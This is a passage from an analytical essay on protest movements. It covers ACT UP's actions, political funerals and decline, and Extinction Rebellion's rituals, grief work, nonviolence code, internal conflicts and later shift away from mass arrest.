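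As at Seabrook, each affinity group kept some members out of jail to support the rest. These supporters had a confidential list of who needed medicine, who wanted bail and whom to call. One of them waited at the scene until the police had taken the whole group, and another followed the first prisoner to the station. The manual also has a section on whether protesters should tell the police their HIV status. Marshals looked after the crowd. *Kicking Butt*, a guide the HIV magazine *POZ* adapted from ACT UP's website, describes marshals and legal-support people as the best protection against the unexpected.

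The police were seldom the worst thing ACT UP members faced. Most of the people arrested at the FDA paid a $25 fine, whereas British anti-nuclear organisers served eighteen months in prison in the 1960s. Members needed one another more when they fell ill than when they were arrested. The Gay Men's Health Crisis and similar organisations already had volunteers who visited the sick, so ACT UP could leave some of the care to them. Friends in the group did much of the rest.

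People also came to ACT UP because they enjoyed it. Marion Banzhaf, a New York member, told Vice that it was sexually charged for men and women alike, and Gould says the erotic atmosphere kept many people coming back. In April 1990 Chicago police arrested close to 150 AIDS activists and put them in one large room because they were short of cells. Gould remembers the officer in charge ordering them to stop kissing and sit "girl-boy-girl-boy". One of them was Ortez Alderson, a Black gay activist who had once gone to prison for destroying draft files and who died that December, aged 38. Every so often he stood up and solemnly announced that there was to be no same-sex kissing in the jail, and everyone started again.

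### Three actions

ACT UP's first national action took place on 11 October 1988 at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Estimates of the crowd run from 1,000 to 1,500. Affinity groups, each with its own plan for attracting cameras, rushed the building in waves, trying to enter through one of its five entrances. Police had sealed it off at 7.30 that morning, so almost no protesters got in, but the cordon also kept many FDA employees out. Police arrested 176 people, by Southern Voice's count.

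The organisers designed the day for television. They sent reporters a press kit and arranged interviews in advance. After the speeches, protesters lined up with placards naming their home states so that each journalist could find someone local to interview. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones with messages such as "I got the placebo". Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with AIDS, climbed the front of the building and taped up a SILENCE=DEATH banner, and the crowd cheered wildly. Within days the FDA announced a plan to speed up approvals, which activists dismissed at the time as politically motivated and ineffective.

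The public reacted much worse to the action at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York on 10 December 1989. ACT UP and an abortion-rights group, the Women's Health Action and Mobilization, were protesting against Cardinal John O'Connor, who opposed condoms and safe-sex teaching in the city's public schools. Gay City News' *Remembering the St. Patrick’s Cathedral Protest, 29 Years Later* (2018) puts the crowd outside at 4,500 or more, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* puts it above 7,000. Inside, some protesters lay down in the aisles or chained themselves to pews, and others shouted during O'Connor's Mass. Police arrested 111 people, 43 of them inside, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

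One protester, a former altar boy named Tom Keane, took a communion wafer, told the priest that opposing safe-sex education was murder, and crumbled it. Some later accounts say he spat it out, but Gay in the 80s (2019) notes that he denied this. His denial made little difference, because Catholics believe the consecrated wafer is the body of Christ, and the press paid far more attention to the wafer than to condoms. O'Connor did not change his position.

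Collins's account of ritual predicts this reaction, since members of a group defend its sacred objects against disrespect. The protest also lacked the authority ACT UP had at the FDA, where the demonstrators were patients confronting the officials who controlled their medicine. Most of the people in the cathedral were worshippers who had no such control. ACT UP had a real grievance, because the cardinal's influence reached schoolchildren who were not Catholics, but the shouting made that argument hard to hear. The protest did make ACT UP known around the world.

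The Ashes Action took place in Washington on 11 October 1992, the same weekend volunteers displayed the AIDS Memorial Quilt, thousands of panels sewn in memory of the dead, on the National Mall. Mourners marched from the Capitol to the White House with the ashes of people they had loved, threw the ashes through the fence onto the lawn, and then sat down in front of mounted police. David Robinson, who organised the march, said the quilt was useful and important but also very beautiful, and he wanted people to see what the beauty left out. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Political Funerals* includes no arrest figure for the day. The action led to no change in policy, and it mattered for what it did for the mourners.

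### Political funerals

The Ashes Action was one of a series of political funerals, in which people hold a real funeral, or carry a body or ashes in procession, as a public protest. The idea came largely from David Wojnarowicz, an artist and a member of ACT UP. At the FDA in 1988, he wore a jacket with a written request that people drop his body on the agency's steps if he died of AIDS. In a 1991 memoir, he worried that his friends were becoming "professional pallbearers" who polished their funeral speeches instead of screaming in the streets. He imagined mourners driving a body to Washington at a hundred miles an hour and throwing it over the White House fence. An affinity group called the Marys read this passage, and one member, Joy Episalla, recalled that they thought it sounded about right.

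Wojnarowicz died in July 1992, and the Marys organised a procession for him through the East Village on the 29th. *Political Funerals* (Streahle, 2026) describes banners and drummers ahead of his coffin, and mourners screaming in the street after someone read from his memoir. His partner, Tom Rauffenbart, scattered his ashes on the White House lawn at a second Ashes Action in 1996.

Mark Fisher planned his own funeral. In a statement called *Bury Me Furiously*, he wrote that many people still did not believe AIDS was a political crisis, and he blamed his death on officials whose neglect he called genocide. In a passage that Time quotes, he wrote that he expected to shock people because Americans are terrified of death. Although the movement was secular, his friends held a service at Judson Memorial Church in New York on 2 November 1992, the day before the presidential election. They then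 carried him in an open coffin to the Republican campaign headquarters. Nursing Clio (2017) describes a banner at the front that gave his name and dates and accused President George Bush of murdering him.

The civil rights movement had held angry funerals too. Streahle describes the one for James Chaney, whom members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered in Mississippi in 1964. Dave Dennis, a fellow activist, was supposed to calm the mourners but told them he was tired of going to funerals and blamed people in Washington. Dennis directed his speech to the mourners, whereas Fisher's mourners took his body to the people they held responsible.

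A Christian funeral offers the bereaved some comfort about where the dead person has gone. ACT UP's funerals did not, but they let a dying member believe that his body would be useful and gave his friends something to do for him. Others asked for the same, which is the best evidence that participants valued this. Tim Bailey, a fashion designer, asked his affinity group to deliver his body to President Clinton's doorstep (Baggett 2004, *Death Wish*). When they tried on 1 July 1993, police trapped them in a car park with the open coffin, and they grew more frustrated and angry. Other political funerals followed until at least 1996. By then ACT UP was much smaller, so the funerals can't have been enough to keep the group from shrinking.

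### Gould on grief and anger

In *Moving Politics* (2009), Gould set out to explain why civil disobedience began when it did. By 1986 gay men had been dying of AIDS for five years while the government did very little, yet the usual responses were nursing, lobbying and candlelit vigils. In her account, gay people were both proud and ashamed of themselves, and they wanted acceptance from a society they resented. Pride moved them to care for the sick, but shame and the fear of further rejection made them keep their politics respectable.

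In June 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Gould argues that this convinced many gay people that good behaviour would never earn them acceptance. ACT UP linked the resulting anger to grief, so that going to a demonstration became the natural thing to do after a funeral. It also encouraged people to be proud of fighting back and of being different, and to believe that the government ought to be ashamed. Gould thinks people's feelings changed through repetition rather than because somebody told them to feel differently. Members chanted, marched and got arrested together week after week, until confrontation felt like the reasonable response.

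Gould bases this on gay newspapers of the period, interviews with activists and her own years as a member. The dates fit her explanation well. The San Francisco sit-ins began within three months of the ruling, and by her account the two New York groups turned to protest that summer and autumn, although the Silence=Death Project had been meeting since 1985. In October 1987, nearly 600 people got themselves arrested at the Supreme Court over the ruling.

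But other things changed at about the same time. The death toll kept rising, and the arrival of AZT gave activists something definite to demand. People who expect to die within a few years also lose little by getting arrested, which is a simpler explanation than one based on emotion. It may apply to Staley, but it doesn't explain the many healthy members, including Gould. The case of Alexis Danzig supports Gould's account. She went to her first meeting about three months after her father died of AIDS, and did little besides ACT UP work for the rest of that year.

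Her evidence is weaker on how common this was. People who joined ACT UP can describe how their grief turned into anger, but interviews with activists seldom include the far larger number of people who grieved and stayed at home. In his 1989 essay *Mourning and Militancy*, Douglas Crimp, an art critic and ACT UP member, warned that activists who treated mourning as a waste of time were hiding from part of their own pain. He wanted them to find room for both mourning and militancy.

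### What ACT UP won

Some gains are fairly easy to credit to ACT UP. In September 1989 Staley and six others disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange over the price of AZT, and the drug's maker cut the price by a fifth within days. The Centers for Disease Control had defined AIDS largely by the infections that gay men got. As a result, many women couldn't easily claim disability benefits and died without an official diagnosis. ACT UP campaigned for years, alongside lawyers who sued the government, until the agency widened the definition in 1993. Gould, in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012), also credits members with ending the exclusion of women from experimental drug trials. Patients also got seats on committees that designed research, much as the men in Denver had asked.

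ACT UP's part in speeding up drug approval is harder to judge. Staley said in 2023 that the FDA gave in to almost all of the group's demands within nine months. A review of Gould's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review says flatly that disruption worked. But agencies rarely write new rules in a week, and the FDA's new rule was already under way before the blockade. Vice President Bush, who headed a task force on cutting regulation, had asked the FDA for faster procedures in August 1988. Conservative and libertarian think tanks wanted the same thing for their own reasons. On the night of the blockade, the right-wing commentator Pat Buchanan told Staley on television that he agreed with him.

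ACT UP deserves more credit for what followed. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's main AIDS research institute, began inviting activists into its discussions. These meetings led to the "parallel track", which let doctors give experimental drugs to patients outside trials. Officials might have loosened the rules eventually without ACT UP, but they would have had less reason to consult patients about how to do it.

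Activists later disagreed about whether they had been right to demand faster drug approval. In 1994 some of those who had demanded it asked the FDA not to rush saquinavir, a new AIDS drug, because they feared nobody would ever find out how well it worked. WETA also mentions that the research budget tripled and hostility to gay people fell after the blockade. ACT UP surely contributed to both changes, but so did the growing number of deaths, and nobody has a good way to separate their effects.

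### The decline

ACT UP shrank quickly in the early 1990s, while the epidemic was still getting worse. In Gould's account, members had believed they could save the lives of people with AIDS, but their friends kept dying even as the group won one victory after another. ACT UP had taught people to turn grief into anger, but it had no practice for dealing with despair, and members didn't feel free to admit they felt it. They began to act as if help were limited, so that a campaign for one group of patients looked like a loss for the others.

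The resulting quarrels followed lines of race, sex and class. By 1990 some members of the Treatment and Data Committee, mostly men and many of them white and HIV-positive, had access to leading scientists and wanted to concentrate on getting drugs faster. Other activists were working for women whose infections didn't count as AIDS, for prisoners, and for people who couldn't afford a doctor. When they spoke, someone would ask what this had to do with AIDS. They accused the committee members of caring only about privileged white men, and the committee members replied that their critics were building a movement on the graves of gay men.

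Members of colour had set up the Majority Action Committee partly to deal with racist assumptions inside ACT UP. Robert Vazquez-Pacheco remembered white members falling into a stunned silence, desperate not to be called racist. Keith Cylar, a Black member, told an interviewer in 1990 that ACT UP was as racist as any other organisation, but that he had no problem working with its white members, who were getting better when people told them exactly what they had done wrong. Gould largely agrees with Cylar. She had worked on the women's and anti-racist campaigns herself, so she is not neutral, but she also quotes Tim Miller, a Chicago member, defending the men who said there was no time for prisoners or women. Miller thought they were desperate rather than prejudiced, and pointed out that many of them died soon afterwards.

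In January 1992 several leading members of Treatment and Data left to form the Treatment Action Group, which people could join only by invitation. ACT UP lost much of its scientific expertise, and the new group no longer had the crowd that had made officials willing to meet its founders. Gould's emphasis on feeling can obscure the practical side of the split. The people who left had won what they had protested for, a place in the meetings where scientists planned the trials, and ACT UP's loud, open Monday meetings were not much help to them there.

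Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 also gave many activists hope that they could stop protesting, but it came ten months after the split. The effective drug combinations of 1996 arrived too late to explain the closure of ACT UP's Chicago chapter in January 1995. Gould adds that gay leaders who expected greater acceptance had turned against confrontation. The deaths also weakened the movement considerably, since they removed experienced organisers every month and exhausted the people who had nursed them. In some cities, despair seems only to have completed a decline that illness and overwork had begun, while in New York the argument over access to scientists was probably at least as important.

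ACT UP never disappeared completely. In 2026, ACT UP New York marked the group's 39th anniversary with a die-in at Palantir, the data-analysis company. It has announced a candlelight vigil, march and die-in to mark 45 years of AIDS. Its partners for a vigil and march at the city's AIDS memorial include Housing Works, a charity that former ACT UP members founded in 1990 to house homeless people with AIDS.

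## How did Extinction Rebellion build ritual and moral authority without a creed?

Extinction Rebellion (XR) began in Britain in 2018 as a campaign of civil disobedience over climate change and the loss of species. Its founders expected members to feel the despair that had worn down ACT UP, and they planned for it from the start. They also planned the arrests, the look of the protests and much of the ceremony. Collins would predict trouble for planned ritual, so XR is a good test of whether it can work.

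The founders belonged to Rising Up!, a small activist network formed in 2016 that had run several little-noticed campaigns. In *Extinction Rebellion*, an overview of research on the movement, Carvalho and Gardner trace the idea for it to a short paper that Roger Hallam, one of the founders, wrote in December 2017. Climate campaigners generally believed that frightening people made them disengage. Hallam agreed that this was true of most people, but he thought 1 to 5 per cent would be frightened enough to act. He wanted to ask those few to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison.

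In 2018 the group toured the country with a recruitment talk that at first attracted mostly existing activists. The campaign took off in October, after the journalist George Monbiot wrote about it in the Guardian and the American senator Bernie Sanders shared the article. At the end of that month about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament and declared a rebellion against the government, and police arrested fifteen of them. In November over 6,000 people closed five London bridges, according to *Radical Hope* (Stuart, 2020).

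XR made three demands of the British government. It should "tell the truth" by declaring a climate and ecological emergency. It should halt the loss of biodiversity and cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025. And it should set up a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public would hear evidence and decide what to do. Anyone who accepted these demands and XR's ten "principles and values" could start a local group, and by June 2021 people had started 1,165 groups in 79 countries.

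### The 3.5 per cent figure

One of the ten principles set a target of mobilising 3.5 per cent of the population, or about 2.3 million people in Britain. The figure comes from the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data with at least 3.5 per cent of the population taking part at its peak had won.

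XR relied far too heavily on this pattern. The campaigns in the data sought to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence, mostly under undemocratic regimes, and none sought to change an elected government's energy policy. A campaign that draws so many people has probably already won over much of the country, so the crowd may be a sign of coming victory rather than its cause. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned against treating the figure as a law. Most successful campaigns had never reached it, the paper reported, and two had reached it and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. The London march against the Iraq war in February 2003 is a near-counterexample from Britain. The organisers counted up to two million people, which would be over 3 per cent of the population, though the police counted far fewer, and the war went ahead.

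The research supports XR's choice of nonviolence and its wish for a large, varied crowd. It gives much less support to XR's other main idea, that mass voluntary arrest would pressure the state into responding. Chenoweth counted participants, not arrests, and people who can't risk a criminal record may stay away from protests that encourage arrest.

XR tried the plan twice on a large scale in 2019. In April it occupied five sites in London for up to two weeks, and police made over 1,100 arrests. It returned in October, and police made about 1,800 more. Parliament declared a climate emergency after the April protests, but Stuart notes that no meaningful action followed. Schoolchildren were striking over the climate at the same time, which also helped bring about the declaration.

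### Who took part

*A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) gives the best picture of who came to the two London protests. The researchers held 303 short interviews there, received 232 completed questionnaires by post, and observed the court hearings of 213 people charged after April. People who returned the questionnaire were probably keener than those who didn't.

XR had set out to find new activists, and it partly succeeded. Nearly three-quarters of the April participants had been on ten or fewer demonstrations. By October, according to Keele University's *Extinction Rebellion’s activists more likely to be new to protesting, study shows*, 12.4 per cent had been arrested at a protest before. In other respects they were typical environmentalists, highly educated, middle-class and on the Left. Aston University reports that 59.1 per cent identified most closely with the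 Green Party and 15.5 per cent with Labour, while hardly any supported the Conservatives.

These figures are hard to reconcile with XR's claim to be "beyond politics", which was its name for the third demand and for its refusal to side with any party. Graeme Hayes, one of the researchers, pointed out that XR was pressing the government to act even though its activists did not think the government could deliver.

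### Four claims to a hearing

Scientists supplied XR's strongest claim to moral authority. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called for rapid and far-reaching changes to keep warming below 1.5°C. XR put almost 900 links about climate change and species loss on its website. British government ministers already said they accepted the science, so XR could accuse them of ignoring their own stated beliefs, much as the Montgomery clergy could accuse their opponents of ignoring the Bible.

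But XR's speakers often went well beyond the scientists. Nita's *Sacred Waters, Sacred Earth* describes a 2019 protest in Somerset where activists poured black oil over a globe in front of a poster that read "12 years to Mass Extinction". The panel had given 2030 as a date for deep cuts in emissions, not for extinction. That October the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil asked an XR spokeswoman for evidence that billions of people would die, and she couldn't produce it. Some members were uneasy too, including a student activist who told the anthropologist Jacob Seagrave that colleagues who expected society to collapse soon were sensationalising the science. Scientists also can't settle how much hardship a country should accept to reach net zero in 2025 instead of 2050, because that is a question of values.

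XR's claim to act for children needed less expertise. In the spoken declaration of October 2018, the rebels refused to "bequeath a dying planet to future generations". That appeal can move people of any party or faith. Its weakness is that future generations can't appoint anyone to represent them. When people with AIDS demanded a say in drug trials, they spoke about risks to their own bodies, while a retired couple from Gloucestershire glued to a road were guessing at what their grandchildren would want. Adult rebels relied on the authority of young people who could speak for themselves, such as Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker. People in poorer countries who were already losing homes and harvests had a similar authority, but few of them were in XR's London crowds.

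Getting arrested was supposed to prove that the rebels meant what they said. *Extinction Rebellion's Disobedient Environmental Citizenism* examines what people who pleaded guilty at the first opportunity said in court, to work out their values and their view of the state. By accepting punishment, they could present themselves as loyal to the law in general, as Rawls thought civil disobedients should. The gesture was sincere, and frightening for people who had never been arrested, but sincerity doesn't show that a policy is good. Some people can also risk arrest more easily than others. XR's older members often had more freedom to volunteer for it, according to the University of St Andrews' description of research by Fitchett.

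Hostile observers were not impressed. *Extremism Rebellion* (2019), a report by the right-leaning London think tank Policy Exchange, condemned XR's strategy of mass lawbreaking and warned the public against applauding or copying its tactics. A British counter-terrorism guide briefly listed XR alongside neo-Nazis and jihadists, which was absurd because XR's protesters sat down in roads and waited for the police. Carvalho and Gardner answer the wider charge of extremism by pointing out that XR asked the state to reform itself and never tried to overthrow it.

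XR's cleverest demand was for a citizens' assembly. Since a random sample of the public would choose the policies, XR didn't have to agree on any, and it could say that it was asking for more democracy. The idea got a partial test in January 2020, when an official climate assembly with 108 members began work. Its conclusions were not binding, and its organisers asked it how to reach net zero by 2050, not by XR's date of 2025. Even without these limits, XR's second demand would have conflicted with its third, because it fixed a date that the assembly should have been left to decide. If the members had heard the evidence and preferred 2040, XR would have had to give up one of the two demands.

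### Declarations, coffins and red robes

Extinction Rebellion began with a ritual, the reading of its declaration aloud outside Parliament. The text appealed to anyone of "sound rational thought, ethical conscience, moral concern, or spiritual belief", which was broad enough to include both atheists and religious believers. The people there took part by declaring themselves in rebellion and then sitting down in the road.

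Seagrave (2023), in *Protest in the Face of Catastrophe*, describes a much more elaborate ceremony on 12 October 2019. He was marching down Oxford Street in London with a noisy crowd chanting "Whose planet? Our planet!" when the march stopped. A rumour spread that everyone had to clear the road for a fire engine, but none came. After a while he heard slow drumming, and a funeral procession appeared. Its members wore black and carried coffins, a huge skull and handmade skeletons of people and extinct animals. Some held pictures of a screaming child with the words "Our Legacy". The crowd fell silent.

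The Red Rebel Brigade, a group of performers in scarlet robes and white face paint, led the procession. They walk very slowly and in silence, often with their palms raised. Doug Francisco, a performer from Bristol, created the brigade for the April 2019 protests. Participants usually say that the red stands for the blood of the lost species or of all living things. The ordinary marchers Seagrave spoke to felt excitement, awe and respect, and had their own theories about what the costumes meant.

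By Collins's standards this worked on the marchers. They were together, they stopped chanting and looked at the same thing, and their mood changed at once. Its effect on shoppers is much less certain. Seagrave thinks that bystanders may have found it eerie and that XR was deliberately playing with cult imagery. ACT UP's political funerals showed onlookers a particular dead man, with a name and dates, whose friends held the president responsible for killing him. XR's empty coffins stood for people and species that had died elsewhere or would die later, so passers-by had to accept the forecast before they could feel the loss.

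Nita, a scholar of religion, argues that an ordinary funeral turns the dead person into someone the living will remember, but extinction leaves nobody to do the remembering. To study how protesters handle that difficulty, she observed more than fifty XR actions between 2019 and 2022, went to weekly meetings in Bath and did ten long interviews. In XR's die-ins, protesters drop to the ground and lie in silence, leaving only the onlookers standing. At the Roman Baths, where the Romans had treated the spring as sacred, activists got into the museum and floated in the pool, one holding a flower, while others formed a protective circle. The organiser was neither Pagan nor religious, but she had a degree in religious studies and told Nita that she "loved ritual".

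XR also has quieter rituals for its meetings. Extinction Rebellion's *Introduction to Regenerative Cultures*, part of its online handbook for members, includes the Solemn Intention Statement, a short text to read aloud at the start or end of a meeting. The reader invites everyone to pause, breathe and perhaps close their eyes, then begins, "Let us take a moment to consider why we are here." The group then recalls its love for humanity and the planet and its wish to protect both, and hopes for the courage to bring peace to everyone it meets. The statement resembles a prayer, but it isn't addressed to a god.

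Groups can use a different text if they prefer, and the handbook offers passages from the historian Howard Zinn and the novelist Arundhati Roy. One alternative tells members that joining the fight will leave them poorer, more tired and more stressed than staying out of it, thanks them, and asks each person to plan an hour or an afternoon of something enjoyable. The choice of texts keeps the practice from becoming a creed, but it probably also makes members less likely to share words they all know by heart, as Montgomery's boycotters did with the hymns they had sung for years.

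### Grief work

XR took its approach to despair mainly from Joanna Macy, an American writer and teacher who combined Buddhism, ecology and systems theory. She began running "despair and empowerment" workshops in the late 1970s. Macy thought that people who suppress their pain about the state of the world go numb, and that expressing it with others restores their ability to act. Local XR groups held grief circles, in which people took turns speaking about what they feared or had lost, and accompanying gratitude circles.

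Many members also attended full workshops in Macy's method, which a separate network runs. Seagrave went to one in York in September 2019 with about fifteen people. It lasted five hours and went through these stages:

1. Gratitude. Everyone sat in a circle and said what they were thankful for. People mentioned friends, animals, the sun and the Yorkshire landscape.
2. Honouring our pain for the world. Participants walked silently around the room, stopped, and stood facing the nearest person with gentle eye contact. They did this five times. In the first three rounds the facilitators read out losses, such as extinct species, the Amazon rainforest and murdered environmentalists. In the last two the partners told each other their fears and hopes. Some people cried or hugged.
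3. Seeing with new eyes. One partner spoke as a member of the present generation and the other as a visitor from the seventh generation to come. Seagrave played the visitor, and his partner apologised to him for leaving him a wasteland.
4. Going forth. The pairs wrote to-do lists for their daily lives and their activism.

Seagrave saw tenderness between people of different ages and levels of commitment. He noticed that hardly anyone talked about the campaign after the workshop, and he describes the mood as relief, not determination. Four participants he interviewed as a group praised the workshop but did not want to analyse it. On this evidence the workshop was good therapy, but it is not clear that it made anyone braver. The therapy may still matter a great deal over time, because a person who would otherwise have burned out can go to the next protest.

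Seagrave spent about seven weeks with XR, mostly in York, and took part in protests in Manchester and London. He argues that grief turns people into XR activists and holds them together, and that the movement treats public mourning as proof that the catastrophe is real. This fits the veteran he calls Luke, who had been campaigning since the 1980s, considered himself a failure and said that grief pervaded everything he did. It fits the student less well, because she thought that people who said "woe is me" about the climate were speaking from privilege, and talked instead about justice for poorer countries.

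Diana Stuart, an American sociologist, found an attitude closer to a secular version of Gandhi's view of failure. In the summer of 2019 she interviewed 25 XR activists in London, Wales and Stroud, the Gloucestershire town where XR began. She hadn't planned to ask about hope, but 84 per cent of them used the word, many to say that they had none. They thought it was too late to stop climate change but meant to carry on anyway. Several told her that they tried not to be attached to the outcome and acted because it was right. One called this "virtue ethics", the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character rather than good results. Stuart calls the attitude radical hope, meaning a commitment to saving whatever can still be saved.

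Less warming is better than more at any temperature, so climate activists always have something left to save. This gives unbelievers a rational reason to persist, whereas Gandhi's followers found theirs in God. It fits oddly with the rest of XR's thinking, because the founders recruited people with a theory of how movements win, which included a specific percentage, and many of those recruits then said that winning was not the point.

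Stuart's interviews can't show how long the attitude lasts. She wrote to 72 people active on XR's Facebook pages and interviewed the 25 who were willing and available, all of them white. The interviews took place a few months after the movement's greatest success, and the sample didn't include people who had drifted away. All 25 spoke well of XR's practices of care, even when they criticised its strategy, and one called XR her "eco-therapy".

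### Regenerative culture and the rebel code

XR calls these practices of care regenerative culture, a term that covers much besides grief. Emily Westwell and Josh Bunting were activist researchers in XR's Manchester group from August to December 2019. In *The regenerative culture of Extinction Rebellion* (2020), they describe it as resting on self-care, people care and planet care. Researchers often call it prefigurative, meaning that members try to live now as they would like society to live later. Because Westwell and Bunting belonged to the group they studied, they could observe its daily workings closely, but they were hardly neutral about its value.

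Much of Extinction Rebellion's guidance consists of plain working rules, most of them ordinary good management. Members should arrive on time, think before agreeing to a task, and hand back tasks they can't finish. They should raise disagreements quickly and without blaming or shaming anyone, rest when they need to, and support people who have been through arrest. A participant in the April 2019 protests, writing for ZNetwork, had gone to London out of duty and was surprised by the "warmth and joy" there.

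Extinction Rebellion's *Nonviolence* sets out the rebel code, six rules for behaviour in the street. Members must show respect to everyone, including the government and the police. They must use no violence, physical or verbal, carry no weapons, and bring no alcohol or illegal drugs. They must also hold themselves accountable and take responsibility for themselves. At large protests, trained volunteers in white high-visibility vests try to calm arguments before they turn violent. ACT UP's rules also banned weapons and drugs, but its members could shout abuse at officials. Extinction Rebellion's ban on verbal violence is closer to Gandhi's rule that his followers must not swear.

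XR says it is nonviolent both on principle and because nonviolence works better. Giving both reasons makes sense for a movement with no shared belief, because a Quaker can accept the first and a strategist the second. This seems to have worked well. Carvalho and Gardner call the movement remarkably dedicated to nonviolence, and on its worst day of violence in London, members of the public attacked its protesters.

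### Is XR secular?

Columnists in the right-wing British press called XR a "death cult" and compared its members to evangelicals possessed by the Holy Spirit. They meant this as an insult, but several scholars have also found religious elements in XR.

Seagrave thinks the movement's intellectual basis was Macy's New Age outlook, in which people save the world by changing their consciousness. At a rally in London, he heard a speaker tell the crowd that they held the "sacred seeds" of a world transformation and that grief was life speaking to them. But he rejects the comparison with millenarian sects, because millenarians welcome disaster in the belief that salvation will follow, whereas XR's members predict disaster in order to prevent it and expect nothing good to come of it.

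Nita traces the rituals to two older sources. Pagans in the road protests of the 1990s, who lived in treehouses in the path of the bulldozers, developed much of the style of direct action that XR uses. She also sees a resemblance to Christianity in how XR's members make themselves vulnerable, offering their bodies for arrest in front of people who may then feel like oppressors. She even calls this kind of Paganism a new Christian movement, which is a very broad use of the word Christian. Her fieldwork supports a more secular reading than her theory does. XR's activists seldom spoke of the Earth as sacred at public events. When a group read out letters to the Earth, they sounded as if they were confessing to one another, and one apologised for treating the Earth like a credit card with no spending limit.

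Gürlesin (2024) studied the Dutch branch in *Social Media, Environmental Activism and Implicit Religion*. Implicit religion is the British scholar Edward Bailey's term for secular commitments that do for people what religion does for believers. Gürlesin collected 5,165 tweets that XR Netherlands posted between 2020 and 2023, coded their vocabulary, and found all six themes he was looking for: common beliefs, a purpose larger than the self, devotion to the cause, belonging, a sense of meaning in life, and hope despite an uncertain future. He also argues that the branch treated science almost as a moral authority, using it to decide what it had to do as well as what was true.

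He drew the six themes from theories of implicit religion and then looked for them, but a striking trade union or a football club would also show most of them. The tweets are also weak evidence about what members feel, because they come from whoever runs the account. Mashruwala similarly decided that Gora, the atheist in Gandhi's ashram, must really be religious. If devotion to a cause were enough to count as religion, no serious movement could be secular.

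XR is secular in the ordinary sense that no church sponsors it and it asks nobody to believe in a god. It has Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist groups, and people with no religion organise many of its rituals. It does treat some things as sacred in Durkheim's sense of valuing them without calculation, and in explaining its second demand it states that life is sacred. Even so, someone who finds New Age language silly may feel as out of place in a gratitude circle as an atheist does at Mass, and XR's critics on the Left thought this New Age style was one reason it stayed so white and middle-class.

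### Canning Town

On 17 October 2019, during the morning rush hour, XR protesters climbed onto a train at Canning Town, an Underground station in a working-class part of east London. Furious commuters dragged them down and assaulted them. In a video that spread quickly, passengers can be heard pointing out that the train was electric.

In an internal XR poll, 72 per cent of activists opposed action on the Underground under any circumstances. The people planning the action had apparently seen the result, but they went ahead because nobody could stop them. XR's affinity groups only had to follow the principles and values, and its working groups could approve a plan if it seemed "safe enough to try". Seagrave blames the lack of any national body that could make a binding decision. ACT UP had the same weakness. Members who disliked an action could only stay away from it, and one man's treatment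 of a communion wafer came to represent the whole group.

The action also failed because stopping people from using low-carbon public transport made no sense to onlookers. Blocking a road full of cars makes some sense to them, even if it annoys them. Senior figures in XR criticised the action, and many members thought it had lost them public support, though it is hard to say how much. The founding of new groups had already slowed after the summer of 2019, so Canning Town can't be the only reason that XR's growth slowed.

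Carvalho and Gardner summarise research by Karen Bell, who found that Extinction Rebellion treated living on little as a lifestyle choice, planned protests without considering working-class communities, and waited for them to join instead of going out to work with them. Some working-class members said that others patronised them in meetings.

The criticism over race was harsher, because it challenged XR's central strategy of seeking arrest. Of 1,032 people arrested in April 2019, 90.3 per cent were white, and only five were Black and eleven Asian. Arrest figures may exaggerate how white the movement was, since Black members had more reason to avoid the police, but that difference in risk was what the critics objected to. XR asked people to hand themselves over to officers and often expressed support for those officers, as though arrest carried little danger. In October 2019 some members sent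 flowers and a thank-you note to the police station in Brixton, where a Black man, Sean Rigg, had died in custody in 2008. In Montgomery, by contrast, people went to jail knowing how dangerous the police were.

XR's American branch added a fourth demand, for racial and indigenous justice, and some British groups adopted it. Others worried that this would break the promise to stay beyond politics. Hallam made matters worse in late 2019 by speaking flippantly about the Holocaust to a German newspaper.

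### After the mass arrests

The 2020 pandemic took away the crowds that XR's rituals and arrests depended on. XR responded with the "rebellion of one", in which a person blocked a road alone. This took great nerve, and the protesters had almost none of the conditions that Collins thinks produce it. Members who wanted more disruption put their energy into offshoots such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil.

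On the last day of 2022, XR's British branch published a statement headed "We Quit", saying it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. The branch promised to put attendance before arrest and relationships before roadblocks, and asked 100,000 people to come to Parliament the following April. The Big One, as XR called the event, ran for four days from 21 April 2023 with the support of some 200 other organisations. Tens of thousands of people came, and the police had little to do. XR gave the government until the last afternoon to open talks, but the government ignored the deadline.

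XR's move away from illegal protest can be read as a correction, because it had always wanted numbers and arrests had been keeping some people away. But XR also gave up the lawbreaking that had made outsiders notice an otherwise ordinary environmental movement. The Big One, a legal protest, was larger than most of XR's illegal ones and got much less attention.

XR has since shrunk. It had 420 local groups in Britain in June 2021 and 230 in May 2024, though part of the drop may come from tidying the list. Worldwide it listed 988 groups in early 2024, fewer than before but in more countries. In October 2024, The Ecologist reported on its campaign to stop insurers from covering fossil fuel projects, a narrower aim than any of the three demands. XR does not seem to have regained the crowds of 2019 or 2023 by 2026. Volunteers were still adding to the handbook pages on regenerative culture in late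 2025, more than two years after XR gave up mass arrest as its main tactic.

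## What did Christian Climate Action add inside Extinction Rebellion?

Christian Climate Action (CCA) had been breaking the law over climate change for about three years when XR began. Ruth Jarman, an Anglican from Hampshire, co-founded it in 2012, according to Green Christian, an environmental group she also works for. Other accounts give 2013 or 2014. Most of the founders had spent years in ordinary campaigning and decided that only direct protest might work. Before XR, the group had around 40 people on its mailing list and got at most ten to a protest, a spokesperson told de Graaf (2023) in *Christians protest against climate change; is involvement growing?*.

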